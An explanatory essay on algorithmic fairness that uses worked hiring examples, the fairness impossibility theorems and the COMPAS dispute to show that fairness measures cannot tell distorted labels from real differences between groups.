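# Can Statistical Bias Correction Tell Distorted Data from Real Group Differences?

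## What a gap between groups can mean

In machine learning, bias correction means changing a system's data, training or outputs to reduce a difference in how it treats groups of people. Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use software that finds patterns in past records to predict, for example, who will repay a loan or do a job well. These predictions often differ, on average, between men and women or between black and white people. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, who study this problem, have built many methods for closing such gaps. Whether a particular gap should be closed depends a good deal on what caused it, and the size of the gap is little help in finding the cause. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that the standard measures of disparity cannot distinguish unjustifiable bias from a difference explained by legitimate, task-relevant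 features.

### Outcomes, labels and corrections

When a bank considers a loan application, the *intended outcome*, meaning what it wants to predict, is whether the applicant would repay. A group's *base rate* is the share of its members for whom the outcome is true, in this case those who would repay. The bank cannot look this up. It has only a *recorded label*, a value in its files that stands for the outcome and may be wrong. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that some credit records count only loans from formal institutions. Immigrant communities, at least historically, did more of their lending informally, so these records understate how reliably their members have repaid.

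Many labels are *proxies*, recorded quantities used in place of the intended outcome. Arrest is a proxy for crime, and a supervisor's rating is a proxy for good work. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, write Y′ for the intended outcome, Y for the recorded label and Ŷ for the model's prediction. Developers train and test their models against Y, but they care about Y′, which they usually cannot measure.

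A *correction* is any statistical change to data, training or outputs that is meant to reduce a gap between groups. Some corrections give certain records more weight, some add a fairness constraint to the training, and others set a different cut-off score for each group afterwards. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) give a hypothetical example of choosing the wrong remedy. An engineer notices that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, so she collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a hiring model that rates women lower, so he collects more records of women. Nothing changes, because his labels are human ratings of the candidates and the new ratings have the same slant as the old ones.

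### Two words that cause trouble

Statistical bias is systematic error, meaning that a record or estimate repeatedly misses the truth in the same direction, while social bias is unfair treatment. Mitchell and colleagues separate the two by imagining that someone could measure crime perfectly. The data would contain no statistical bias, but they would still reflect the society that produced them, including its choices about what to define as a crime. A person could reasonably object to a policy built on such data.

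*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) states that a real difference between populations is not a systematic error, however unfair it may be. Better sampling and measurement can correct errors but not an injustice, which an algorithm may reproduce quite accurately, as *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) points out. From here on, "bias" means systematic error, not unfair treatment. *Label bias*, for example, means errors in the recorded label that are more common, or run in a different direction, for one group than for another.

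In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other and the pattern comes from chance or a third factor. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tidal range and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because the moon's phase affects both. This correlation is spurious, but brightness would still predict the tides fairly well. Bell and Wang found that machine-learning researchers mostly use the word more loosely, and may call a pattern spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, is not one a human would use, or does harm.

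None of these quite fits the question of whether a group difference is real. Here, a gap is spurious if it would vanish once someone measured the intended outcome correctly for everyone in both groups. A gap in job performance that comes from unequal schooling is not spurious, even though group membership itself did not make anyone a worse worker.

### Three explanations for the same gap

When records show one group doing worse than another, they may misrepresent that group. If police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same act, that group will look more criminal in the records than it is. Records can also mislead because of who is missing from them, as when a bank learns about repayment only from the people it chose to lend to.

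Medical records probably contain gaps of this kind. According to *Autism Diagnosis Among US Children and Adults, 2011-2022*, the ratio of boys to girls among diagnosed children fell from 4.29 to 3.01 over those years, as diagnoses rose much faster in girls. The earlier records probably missed many girls, since the condition's true sex ratio is very unlikely to have changed so quickly. We can't tell from the falling ratio how many girls were missed, or how much of the remaining gap is real.

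A recorded difference may also be accurate but caused by past or present injustice. In *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017) studied cashiers in a French grocery chain who worked with different managers on different days, on nearly random schedules. Minority cashiers were absent more often and scanned items more slowly on days with managers who showed bias on an implicit association test (a reaction-time measure of attitudes). Majority cashiers did not react this way. The effect apparently arose because biased managers interacted less with minority staff, who then put in less effort. A till log that shows a slow shift is therefore correct, but the manager is part of the reason the shift was slow. Averaged over all days, minority and majority cashiers performed equally well, so unfair treatment can occur even when there is no gap between groups.

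Suresh and Guttag call this kind of problem historical bias ("bias" in the social sense) and stress that it remains even with perfect measurement and sampling. Their example is an image search for "CEO" in 2018, when women ran 5% of the Fortune 500 companies. Results showing 5% women would have been accurate, but not necessarily acceptable. People can also disagree about whether a given difference counts as historical bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a dependence on a sensitive characteristic that in principle should not exist, and adds that its presence depends on a prior assumption about how the groups compare.

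Finally, the record may be accurate and the difference may have causes that involve no injustice. Yeom and Tschantz cite physical strength in men and women as an example. A model that had to predict "strong" equally often for both sexes could become too inaccurate to be useful.

Better measurement can show whether a recorded difference between groups is accurate, but not whether injustice caused it, because a just history and an unjust one can produce the same correct figure. Whether anyone may act on an accurate difference is a separate moral question.

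A gap between groups in the data is often partly real and partly a distortion. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) note in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* that a biased process of observation can make a true difference between groups look larger than it is. The true difference may itself be partly the result of injustice.

### Gaps that a model adds

A model can also exaggerate a difference in its training data. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) used records from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants on their risk of reoffending. In those records, black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score. When the researchers trained a logistic regression, a common statistical model, on the records, its predictions raised that ratio to 2.66. The COMPAS formula is a trade secret,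 so the result comes from a model trained on COMPAS data and is only indirect evidence about COMPAS itself.

This can happen when examples are scarce. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, trained a language model to mark short science answers by eighth-grade pupils in California. Human markers had given the top score less often to pupils who were still learning English. The model widened that gap on all five test questions, though only by 3.4 to 9.0% of its original size. Top-scoring answers from English learners made up less than 1% of the data, so marking them correctly would do little to reduce the average error that training minimises. The researchers had deliberately kept only 1% of the training data to imitate a shortage.

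Cofone and Khern-am-nuai expect most decision-making models to be more biased than their data wherever the data reflect social inequality. But models do not always exaggerate the bias in their data. In the experiments of *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), a basic image generator trained on celebrity photographs, 58% of them of women, produced women in nearly the same proportion. Deeper versions exceeded that proportion, but enlarging the basic version without deepening it did not have this effect. Studies of language models, however, typically find stronger biases in the outputs than in the training data, according to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026).

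### An employer in two possible worlds

A hypothetical employer has records on 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B. In each group, 500 people hold a certificate. The records list 400 certificate holders in A and 200 in B as good workers, and nobody without a certificate. The recorded rate of good work is therefore 40% in A and 20% in B.

In World 1 the record is accurate. In World 2 it is accurate for A and for everyone without a certificate, but 400 of B's certificate holders are good workers and the record misses half of them. Both groups in World 2 have a true base rate of 40%, so the gap in the record is spurious.

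The employer is considering two rules for future applicants, who resemble the people in its files. It could hire only the certificate holders from A, or those from both groups. Each poor worker hired or good one turned away counts as an error.

| Rule | Errors in World 1 | Errors in World 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hire certificate holders from A only | 300 | 500 |
| Hire certificate holders from both groups | 400 | 200 |

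Both rules hire A's 500 certificate holders, of whom 100 are poor workers, so every figure in the table includes those 100 errors. The rest come from B:

- Hiring from A only, in World 1, turns away B's 200 good workers, for a total of 300.
- The same rule in World 2 turns away 400 good workers from B, which makes 500.
- Hiring from both groups in World 1 takes on 300 poor workers from B, which makes 400.
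- In World 2 only 100 of B's certificate holders are poor workers, so hiring from both groups makes 200 errors.

The better rule in one world is the worse rule in the other, but the employer's records are the same in both. Tested against those records, hiring from A only produces 300 errors and hiring from both groups produces 400. Training software to minimise errors on the records will therefore lead to hiring from A only, which in World 2 makes two and a half times as many actual errors as hiring from both groups.

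World 1 doesn't specify why fewer people in B do good work. The cause may be injustice or something else, and the error counts are the same either way. World 2 is a plain case of label bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments that create label bias the same way, by flipping some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. Even a small amount had a sizable effect on the fairness of the resulting models, and label bias did more damage than a shortage of data on the group.

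The two worlds also match a pair of assumptions that Friedler and colleagues named. "What you see is what you get" assumes that the observations reflect the truth, as in World 1, and "we're all equal" assumes that the groups do not differ in the quality that matters, as in World 2. Yeom and Tschantz think neither is likely to be true in practice, and the example can also cover cases in between. Let *g* be the number of good workers among B's 500 certificate holders. Hiring from A only makes 100 + *g* errors, and hiring from both groups makes 100 + (500 − *g*), so hiring from both is better when *g* is above 250. The record lists 200 good workers in B, so hiring from both is better if only slightly more than 50 others went unrecorded, even though most of the recorded gap would still be real.

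Hiring from A only also exaggerates the gap in the records. It gives jobs to 50% of group A and to nobody in group B, so a gap of 20 percentage points in the records becomes a gap of 50 points in the decisions. This happens because a yes-or-no rule turns an 80% chance of good work into a yes and a 40% chance into a no. Yeom and Tschantz use the term *disparity amplification* for an output gap larger than the gap in the intended outcome. By that standard, hiring from A only fails in both worlds, since the true gap is 20 points in World 1 and zero in World 2. Hiring from both groups passes in both worlds, but in World 1 it makes 100 more errors than hiring from A only. Avoiding exaggeration therefore doesn't guarantee the fewest mistakes. To choose the rule that makes the fewest, the employer has to know whether B has more than 250 good workers among its certificate holders. Its files show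 only the 200 who were recorded as good, so it needs other evidence to tell which world it is in.

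## How fairness measures behave when base rates differ

Failing a fairness test does not show an employer whether its data are distorted or the groups really differ. Most such tests compare a rate of selection, success or error across groups, and are easy to compute. But when base rates differ, the best-known measures are mathematically incompatible, so every system will fail at least one of them, even if its data are perfect.

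### Four measures

As before, Y is the recorded label and Ŷ is the prediction, which here is either yes (1) or no (0). G is a person's group, and S is a score between 0 and 1. The vertical bar means "given", so P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is the probability that the prediction is yes for a member of group a.

- *Demographic parity*: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b). The employer hires the same share of each group.
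- *Equalized odds*: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), both for y = 1 and for y = 0. Good workers have the same chance of a job whichever group they belong to, and so do poor workers.
- *Predictive parity*: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b). Among new hires, the same share of each group turn out to be good workers. This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV.
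- *Calibration within groups*: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g. Of the applicants who score 30%, 30% are good workers, in A and in B alike.

Hiring certificate holders from both groups meets demographic parity, because half of each group gets a job. By the employer's records, this rule hires every good worker in both groups, but it also hires about 17% of A's poor workers and 37.5% of B's, so it fails equalized odds. It also fails predictive parity, because the share of hires recorded as good workers (PPV) is 80% in A and 40% in B.

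### Why the error rates cannot all match

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives a formula for a group's false positive rate (FPR) in terms of its PPV, its recorded base rate *p*, and its false negative rate (FNR). In the hiring example, the FPR is the share of poor workers who get a job, and the FNR is the share of good workers whom the software turns down.

The derivation takes three steps. Good workers make up a share *p* of the group, and the software picks 1 − FNR of them, so correct picks amount to *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct pick there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the wrong picks as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who are poor workers, gives the false positive rate:

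FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. The false positive rate equals p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR), where p is the base rate, so only the first factor differs between the groups. For example, suppose two groups of 2,000 people have base rates of 40% and 20%, and both have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.25. The first group then has 150 false positives among the 1,200 people without the outcome, a rate of 12.5%, while the second has 75 among 1,600, a rate of about 4.7%.

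| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good workers | 800 | 400 |
| Good workers hired | 600 | 300 |
| Poor workers hired | 150 | 75 |
| All poor workers | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 4.7% |

Group A has a higher false positive rate because it has fewer poor workers, who form the denominator of that rate, and more good workers with whom the software can confuse them. Nothing in the table involves prejudice or bad data. The higher rate benefits A's poor workers in hiring, but it would be harmful in a criminal court, where a "positive" is a prediction of crime.

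Chouldechova lists three options for a developer, who can let the false negative rates, the false positive rates or the PPVs differ between the groups. Some options worsen the software's decisions more than others. To bring A's false positive rate down to 4.7% while keeping its PPV at 80%, the software would have to miss 72% of A's good workers. If B instead has A's error rates of 12.5% and 25%, its PPV falls from 80% to 60%. Software that never picks a poor worker can avoid this choice, because its PPV is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in both groups.

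### The same conflict for scores

Many systems output probabilities and leave the decision to a person. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked whether a score could satisfy three conditions at once. The first is calibration within groups. The other two adapt equalized odds to scores. Among people for whom the outcome is true, the average score should be the same in each group, and the same should hold among people for whom it is false.

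Their theorem is that a score can meet all three only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of the poor workers and *y* that of the good workers, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, which rearranges to *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)](1 − *y*).

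With a base rate of 40%, *x* is two-thirds of 1 − *y*, and with a base rate of 20%, it is a quarter of 1 − *y*. Both can be true only if 1 − *y* is zero, in which case every good worker scores 1 and every poor worker scores 0.

The first exception, perfect prediction, is very rare. When base rates are equal, the second exception, a score that gives everyone the base rate satisfies all three conditions but does not help choose between applicants, and a more informative score may still violate one of them. The theorem applies to human judgement as well as software, even when the scorer knows the exact probability of the outcome for each kind of applicant.

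Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of this result. If a score meets all three conditions to within a small error ε, then the data must be close to equal base rates or to perfect prediction, within a margin that shrinks to zero as ε does. So when base rates are far apart and prediction is mediocre, no score can come very close to meeting all three conditions. The result still allows compromises in which each condition fails by a noticeable amount.

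### What demographic parity rules out

Demographic parity is popular partly because nobody needs to know the outcomes to check it. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, examined how it combines with equalized odds ("statistical parity" is another name for demographic parity). A group's selection rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR, where TPR, the true positive rate, is 1 − FNR. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, the selection rates differ by

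(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × (TPR − FPR),

where *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the two base rates. This is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the latter case a good applicant has no better chance than a bad one, and the system is in effect a lottery.

Their hypothetical bank preselects mortgage applicants from two groups, of whom 33% and 10% would repay on time. A lottery that picks 30% of all applicants meets both measures. A better classifier, with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% for both groups, selects 43% of the first group and 34% of the second. If the bank instead selects 30% of each group and keeps the true positive rate at 70%, the false positive rates differ, at 10% for the first group and about 26% for the second. Kleinberg and colleagues had already pointed out a similar conflict for scores. Perfect prediction does not resolve the conflict in the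 bank example, because a perfect predictor selects each group at its base rate.

When base rates differ, a perfect predictor must lose some accuracy to satisfy demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019) derived the minimum loss in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. A group's error rate is at least the absolute difference between its selection rate and its base rate. If two groups with base rates *p*₀ and *p*₁ have the same selection rate *q*, their error rates add up to at least |*q* − *p*₀| + |*q* − *p*₁|, which is never less than the gap between the base rates. For groups of equal size, the overall error rate is the average of the two, so it is at least half the gap.

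Suppose an employer can predict perfectly who will be a good worker, but must hire equal numbers from two groups of 1,000 applicants. Group A has 400 good workers (a base rate of 40%) and group B has 200 (20%). If the employer hires 300 from each group, it rejects 100 good workers from A and hires 100 poor ones from B. If it hires 200 from each, it rejects 200 good workers from A and makes no errors in B. If it hires 400 from each, it hires 200 poor workers from B and makes no errors in A. In all three cases, it makes 200 errors in 2,000 decisions, an error rate of 10%.

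The overall error rate depends on the sizes of the groups. If B were only a tenth of the applicants, hiring 40% of each group would produce an overall error rate of 2%, though 20% of B's members would receive the wrong decision. Zhao and Gordon note that the overall error rate can be low even when the error rate in a minority group is high. The bound is less informative for an imperfect predictor, because such a predictor may already make more errors than the bound requires, and demographic parity need not add to them.

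This analysis assumes that the labels are correct. In World 2, B really has 400 good workers, and a perfect predictor of the intended outcome would hire 400 people from each group. It would satisfy demographic parity and make no mistakes. Measured against the employer's records, however, it would appear to make 200 errors, all in group B, which is exactly the 10% that the theorem requires.

### The COMPAS dispute

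These results came out of a public argument about COMPAS, the risk tool for US defendants. In 2016 ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the scores of people whom the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters matched the scores to court records and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted any score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending.

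| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (recorded base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the error rates. Black defendants with no new arrest were nearly twice as likely as white defendants with none to have a higher-risk score, while white defendants were much more likely to have a low score among people who did have a new arrest. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a fair tool should have equal predictive values for both groups, and that COMPAS did. Its public statement, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias.

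The figures in the table all come from ProPublica's own counts, and they support both calculations. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. The difference is small and does not make the scores look harsher on black defendants. Predictive parity held less well for low scores. Among those with low scores, 35% of black defendants and 29% of white defendants were arrested again.

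Applying Chouldechova's identity to each column reproduces the false positive rates of 45% and 23%. The identity also shows how much of the gap came from the base rates. If both groups had had the PPV and false negative rate of the whole sample (61% and 37%), their false positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26%. Equalising both error rates at the overall level would have given PPVs of roughly 67% and 56%. Northpointe could not have equalised all three measures, but Chouldechova found that letting the PPVs differ even slightly allowed a fairly large range of error rates, so the company had some choice about which gap to accept.

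*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing mistake had inflated the dataset's two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affected the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main comparison still held.

### One threshold for everyone

Some researchers concluded that error rates are the wrong thing to compare. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues imagine a judge who wants to prevent violent crime without locking up too many people. Let *c* be the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining someone whose risk is *r* brings an expected gain of *r* − *c*, so the judge should detain everyone whose risk is above *c* and release everyone below it, regardless of race. They prove that if the judge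 must also meet demographic parity, or equalise false positive rates, the best rule generally needs a different threshold for each group.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give an example from Broward County. Suppose society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which sets the detention threshold at a 25% risk. Equal false positive rates would then require a threshold of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The 2018 text prints these figures the other way round, but its discussion of who is worse off fits only this order.) The court would detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a black defendant with a 28% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that much of the extra crime would fall on black communities, since most victims of violent crime know the offender.

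They also show that a lower false positive rate can come from worse predictions. The Broward scores they built ranked black and white defendants by risk about equally well. When they deliberately made the scores less accurate for black defendants, the false positive rates became equal only once those scores were barely better than chance. At that point, which black defendants were detained depended mostly on luck.

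One of several replies, from Chouldechova, concerns the people who bear the errors. If a high-risk rating adds a year to a sentence, the false positive rates in the COMPAS table mean that black defendants who would not reoffend serve about two and a half months more, on average, than white defendants who would not. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that such people have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. Longer criminal records don't fully explain the difference. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a false positive were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

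Corbett-Davies and Goel would answer that a false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. If prosecutors began charging many more black people with minor drug offences, and judges released these low-risk defendants, the false positive rate for black defendants would fall, even though nobody already in the system would be better off and the newly charged would be worse off. This seems right as a warning about the statistic, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who bears the errors. Philosophers have since defended particular measures on moral grounds, which arithmetic alone cannot settle.

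Other objections concern the judge's calculation, which in the 2017 theorem includes only immediate costs and benefits. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept several of these objections. Detaining a black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, and that could justify different thresholds. A decision about one person may also affect others, as when a college values a diverse student body.

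The most important condition for a single threshold to be fair is that the scores be accurate, which calibration does not guarantee. Suppose a bank scores applicants by postcode alone, ignoring their incomes and credit histories. If black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated within groups. But the bank would still turn away creditworthy black applicants who live in poorer areas, much as banks once did under the illegal practice of redlining.

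### Gaps that appear or vanish with pooling

A fairness measure can also give a different result when the analyst changes the pool of people. Suppose an employer uses screening software for warehouse and finance jobs. In the first case below, 80% of group A's applicants want warehouse jobs and 80% of group B's want finance jobs. In the second case, the two groups' preferences are swapped.

| | Warehouse (A / B) | Finance (A / B) | Both jobs together (A / B) |
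| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1: share the software recommends | 60% / 60% | 20% / 20% | 52% / 28% |
| Case 2: share the software recommends | 60% / 45% | 20% / 15% | 28% / 39% |

In case 1, the software recommends both groups equally often for each job, but B's pooled recommendation rate is much lower because most of B applied for the job with fewer places. In case 2, the software recommends B less often for both jobs, but B's pooled rate is higher than the other group's.

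*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real hiring. The researchers studied about 4 million applications to some 150 employers, all of which used screening algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. They applied the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that flags a selection process when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most-selected group's. Their own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, reports no adverse impact when they pooled all the vendor's recommendations. When they analyzed each position separately, 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and these positions drew 25.87% of Black applicants' applications. Fortune (2026) reported that even grouping the positions by occupation hid the pattern.

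According to *Stanford Study* (Curry, 2026), the applications date from December 2018 to December 2022, so newer screening tools may behave differently. Like demographic parity, the four-fifths rule compares selection rates. If a position fails the rule, its screening may rely on a distorted measure of ability or an accurate measure of something that differs between the applicant groups, and we can't tell which from the selection rates alone.

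Pooling also affects measures that use outcomes. COMPAS scores were approximately calibrated by race in the Broward data, but not by sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. An audit by race alone would miss this difference. Splitting the data more finely can also miss unfairness. For example, comparing applicants within each job leaves out any unfairness in how people came to apply for that job.

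### The same tests on a distorted record

Every measure here except demographic parity compares predictions with the recorded label and treats that label as true. Chouldechova acknowledges this problem for COMPAS, where the label is a new arrest and many offenders are never identified by the police. If the label is wrong more often for one group, a system can fail a fairness test using the recorded labels but pass it using the true outcomes, or the reverse.

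The employer's two worlds provide an example of each. On the records, the rule of hiring certificate holders from both groups fails equalized odds and predictive parity in both worlds. In World 1, the failure reflects a real difference in base rates. In World 2, the rule actually meets both measures. Of the new hires from each group, 80% are good workers, and the false positive rate is about 17% in both groups.

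In the worked example, each group has 2,000 people, and the software's PPV is 80% and its false negative rate 25% in both groups when measured on the employer's records. It therefore satisfies predictive parity on those records. But if B's true base rate is 40%, as in World 2, then B has 800 good workers. The software picks only 375 people from B, so it must miss at least 425 of the 800, or 53%, compared with 25% in A, and an auditor working from the employer's files would not see this difference.

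Demographic parity doesn't use labels, so wrong labels don't affect it, but it can't detect them either. Hiring from both groups satisfies it in World 1 and World 2, and hiring only from A violates it in both worlds.

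## Why the records alone cannot show which gaps are real

The employer needs to know whether its records miss good workers in group B. No fairness measure or other statistical method can determine this from the records alone, as a few lines of algebra show.

### One set of records, many possible truths

Let *r* be the true rate of the intended outcome among members of a group who share certain features, for example the share of B's certificate holders who are good workers. Suppose the record misses a share *b* of the group's true positives, whatever their features, and never lists a negative as a positive. Then

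recorded rate = (1 − *b*) × *r*.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies a version of this equation to crime, where the missed positives are people who reoffend without getting caught.

The data contain only the left-hand side. For B's certificate holders it is 40%, which could be 1 × 40%, as in World 1, or 0.5 × 80%, as in World 2, or 0.8 × 50%. A quantity is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, so the base rate here is not identifiable. A method that uses only features, group and recorded label has the same input in both worlds, so it must give the same answer. If it correctly reports a spurious gap in World 2, it will also report one in World 1, where the gap is real.

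More data would not help. Records from a million more group B workers, with the same errors, would only give a more precise estimate of the recorded rate of 40%. A better model would not help either, because it would only match the recorded rates more closely. A model that gives each of B's certificate holders a score of 40% is perfectly calibrated to the records, but in World 2 their true rate is 80%.

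Testing a model against distorted labels can make it look fairer as it becomes less fair. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes experiments with software that outlines objects in pictures. The researchers deliberately damaged one group's labels and kept the correct ones for comparison. When they raised the damage from 50% to 75% on a set of celebrity photographs, the accuracy gap between groups fell from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the damaged labels, but rose from 5.5% to 17.0% when measured against the correct ones.

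The same problem arises in positive-unlabeled learning, a branch of machine learning for data in which some positive cases are labeled and every other case could be positive or negative. Medical records are like this because they list the diseases doctors have found but seldom the ones a patient doesn't have. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain that labels can be scarce either because positives are rare or because few positives get labeled. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, give the example of intimate partner violence. Doctors diagnose only about 25% of true cases, and the share varies between racial groups.

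### What the records rule out

The records do set some limits. A true rate can't exceed 100%, so *b* is at most 1 minus the highest recorded rate in the group. The highest rate in group B is the certificate holders' 40%, so *b* is at most 0.6. Nobody in B without a certificate has a record of good work, and under these assumptions that means none of them are good workers.

If the record is accurate for group A, whose base rate is then 40%, the possibilities for B run as follows.

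| Share of B's good workers missed (*b*) | Good workers among B's 500 certificate holders | B's base rate | Rule with fewer errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (World 1) | 200 | 20% | Hire from A only |
| 0.2 | 250 | 25% | Equal |
| 0.5 (World 2) | 400 | 40% | Hire from both groups |
| 0.6 | 500 | 50% | Hire from both groups |

B's base rate therefore lies between 20% and 50%, and the records don't show which group has more good workers. Given the records, the employer's decision depends only on what share of B's good workers managers overlook. If that share is more than a fifth, the employer should hire from both groups.

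These limits depend on the assumptions. If *b* can vary with a worker's features, the record might miss every good worker who lacks a certificate, and B's base rate could be anything from 20% to 100%. If managers also rate some poor workers as good, the rate could be below 20%.

### Missing people look like a low base rate

The same ambiguity arises when every label is correct but some people are missing from the file. Suppose group B has 1,000 members, of whom 400 are good workers, and 250 of the good ones leave before the employer starts keeping records. The file then covers 750 people, of whom 150, or 20%, are good workers. A complete file on a group of 750 with a true base rate of 20% could look exactly the same. In general, if a group's base rate is *p* and each positive has a chance *k* of staying in the sample, while every negative stays, the sample shows a base rate of

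*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*).

In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) demonstrated this with experiments on outlier detection, in which software flags unusual cases, such as possible fraud, without training on labels. They simulated two groups of 1,000 people with equal base rates, then deleted positives from one group with a probability ranging from 1% to 80%. Separately, they simulated groups whose base rates differed from the start. One widely used detector, Local Outlier Factor, showed much the same pattern of unfairness in both cases.

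The experiment used simulated data because nobody knows which distortions, if any, a real dataset contains. It is therefore good evidence that distorted data and real group differences can look alike, but it does not show how often either occurs.

### Two assumptions the data cannot test

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian's general theory of this problem separates the *construct space*, which holds the qualities a decision-maker would like to use, from the *observed space*, which holds the available measurements. A college may care about an applicant's grit but have only a questionnaire score for it. They treat their two worldviews as axioms about these spaces. "What you see is what you get" concerns how the two spaces relate, while "we're all equal" concerns the construct space alone. Both axioms allow for a small error, which Yeom and Tschantz omit from their simpler versions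 in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018).

In the employer's case, each worldview is an assumption about *b*. "What you see is what you get" sets it to zero. "We're all equal" makes the base rates match, so *b* is 0.5 if A's record is accurate. If A's record might miss people too, *b* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6. The records fit all of these values equally well, so they can't be evidence for or against either worldview.

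Friedler and colleagues prove that a rule that treats people with similar measurements similarly is fair to individuals if the measurements match the construct. A rule that gives groups similar outcomes does not discriminate if the groups are equal in the construct. Each kind of rule can fail under the other assumption. For instance, giving groups similar outcomes when they differ in the construct disadvantages the group that is better at the task.

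They also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may differ but a decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, perhaps because the difference comes from the quality of their schools. They point out that the mathematics is the same on both readings. But if careful measurement shows that the employer is in World 1, someone who believes as a matter of fact that A and B are equal should give up that belief, while someone who holds the moral view has no reason to abandon it.

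Algorithms that correct label bias build in assumptions of this kind. *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias* (Anchlia and Choi) assumes that the true label is independent of group. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2023) assumes that errors depend only on group and true label. Users of *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) write down the distortion they believe occurred.

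### What restores an answer

To find *b*, the employer needs information that its records don't contain. The simplest kind is a known error rate. If an audit finds that the managers overlook half of B's good workers, the employer can divide the recorded base rate of 20% by 0.5 to get 40%.

A set of cases that are sure to be positive can also be used to estimate *b*. Suppose 50 of B's certificate holders have passed a trial that no poor worker could pass, and the records list only 25 of them as good. Then *b* is 0.5, provided that managers overlook these 50 as often as other good workers. This may well be false, since people who do brilliantly in a trial are probably hard to overlook, and the estimate of *b* would then be too low. Bekker and Davis describe a similar pattern in medicine, where diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose.

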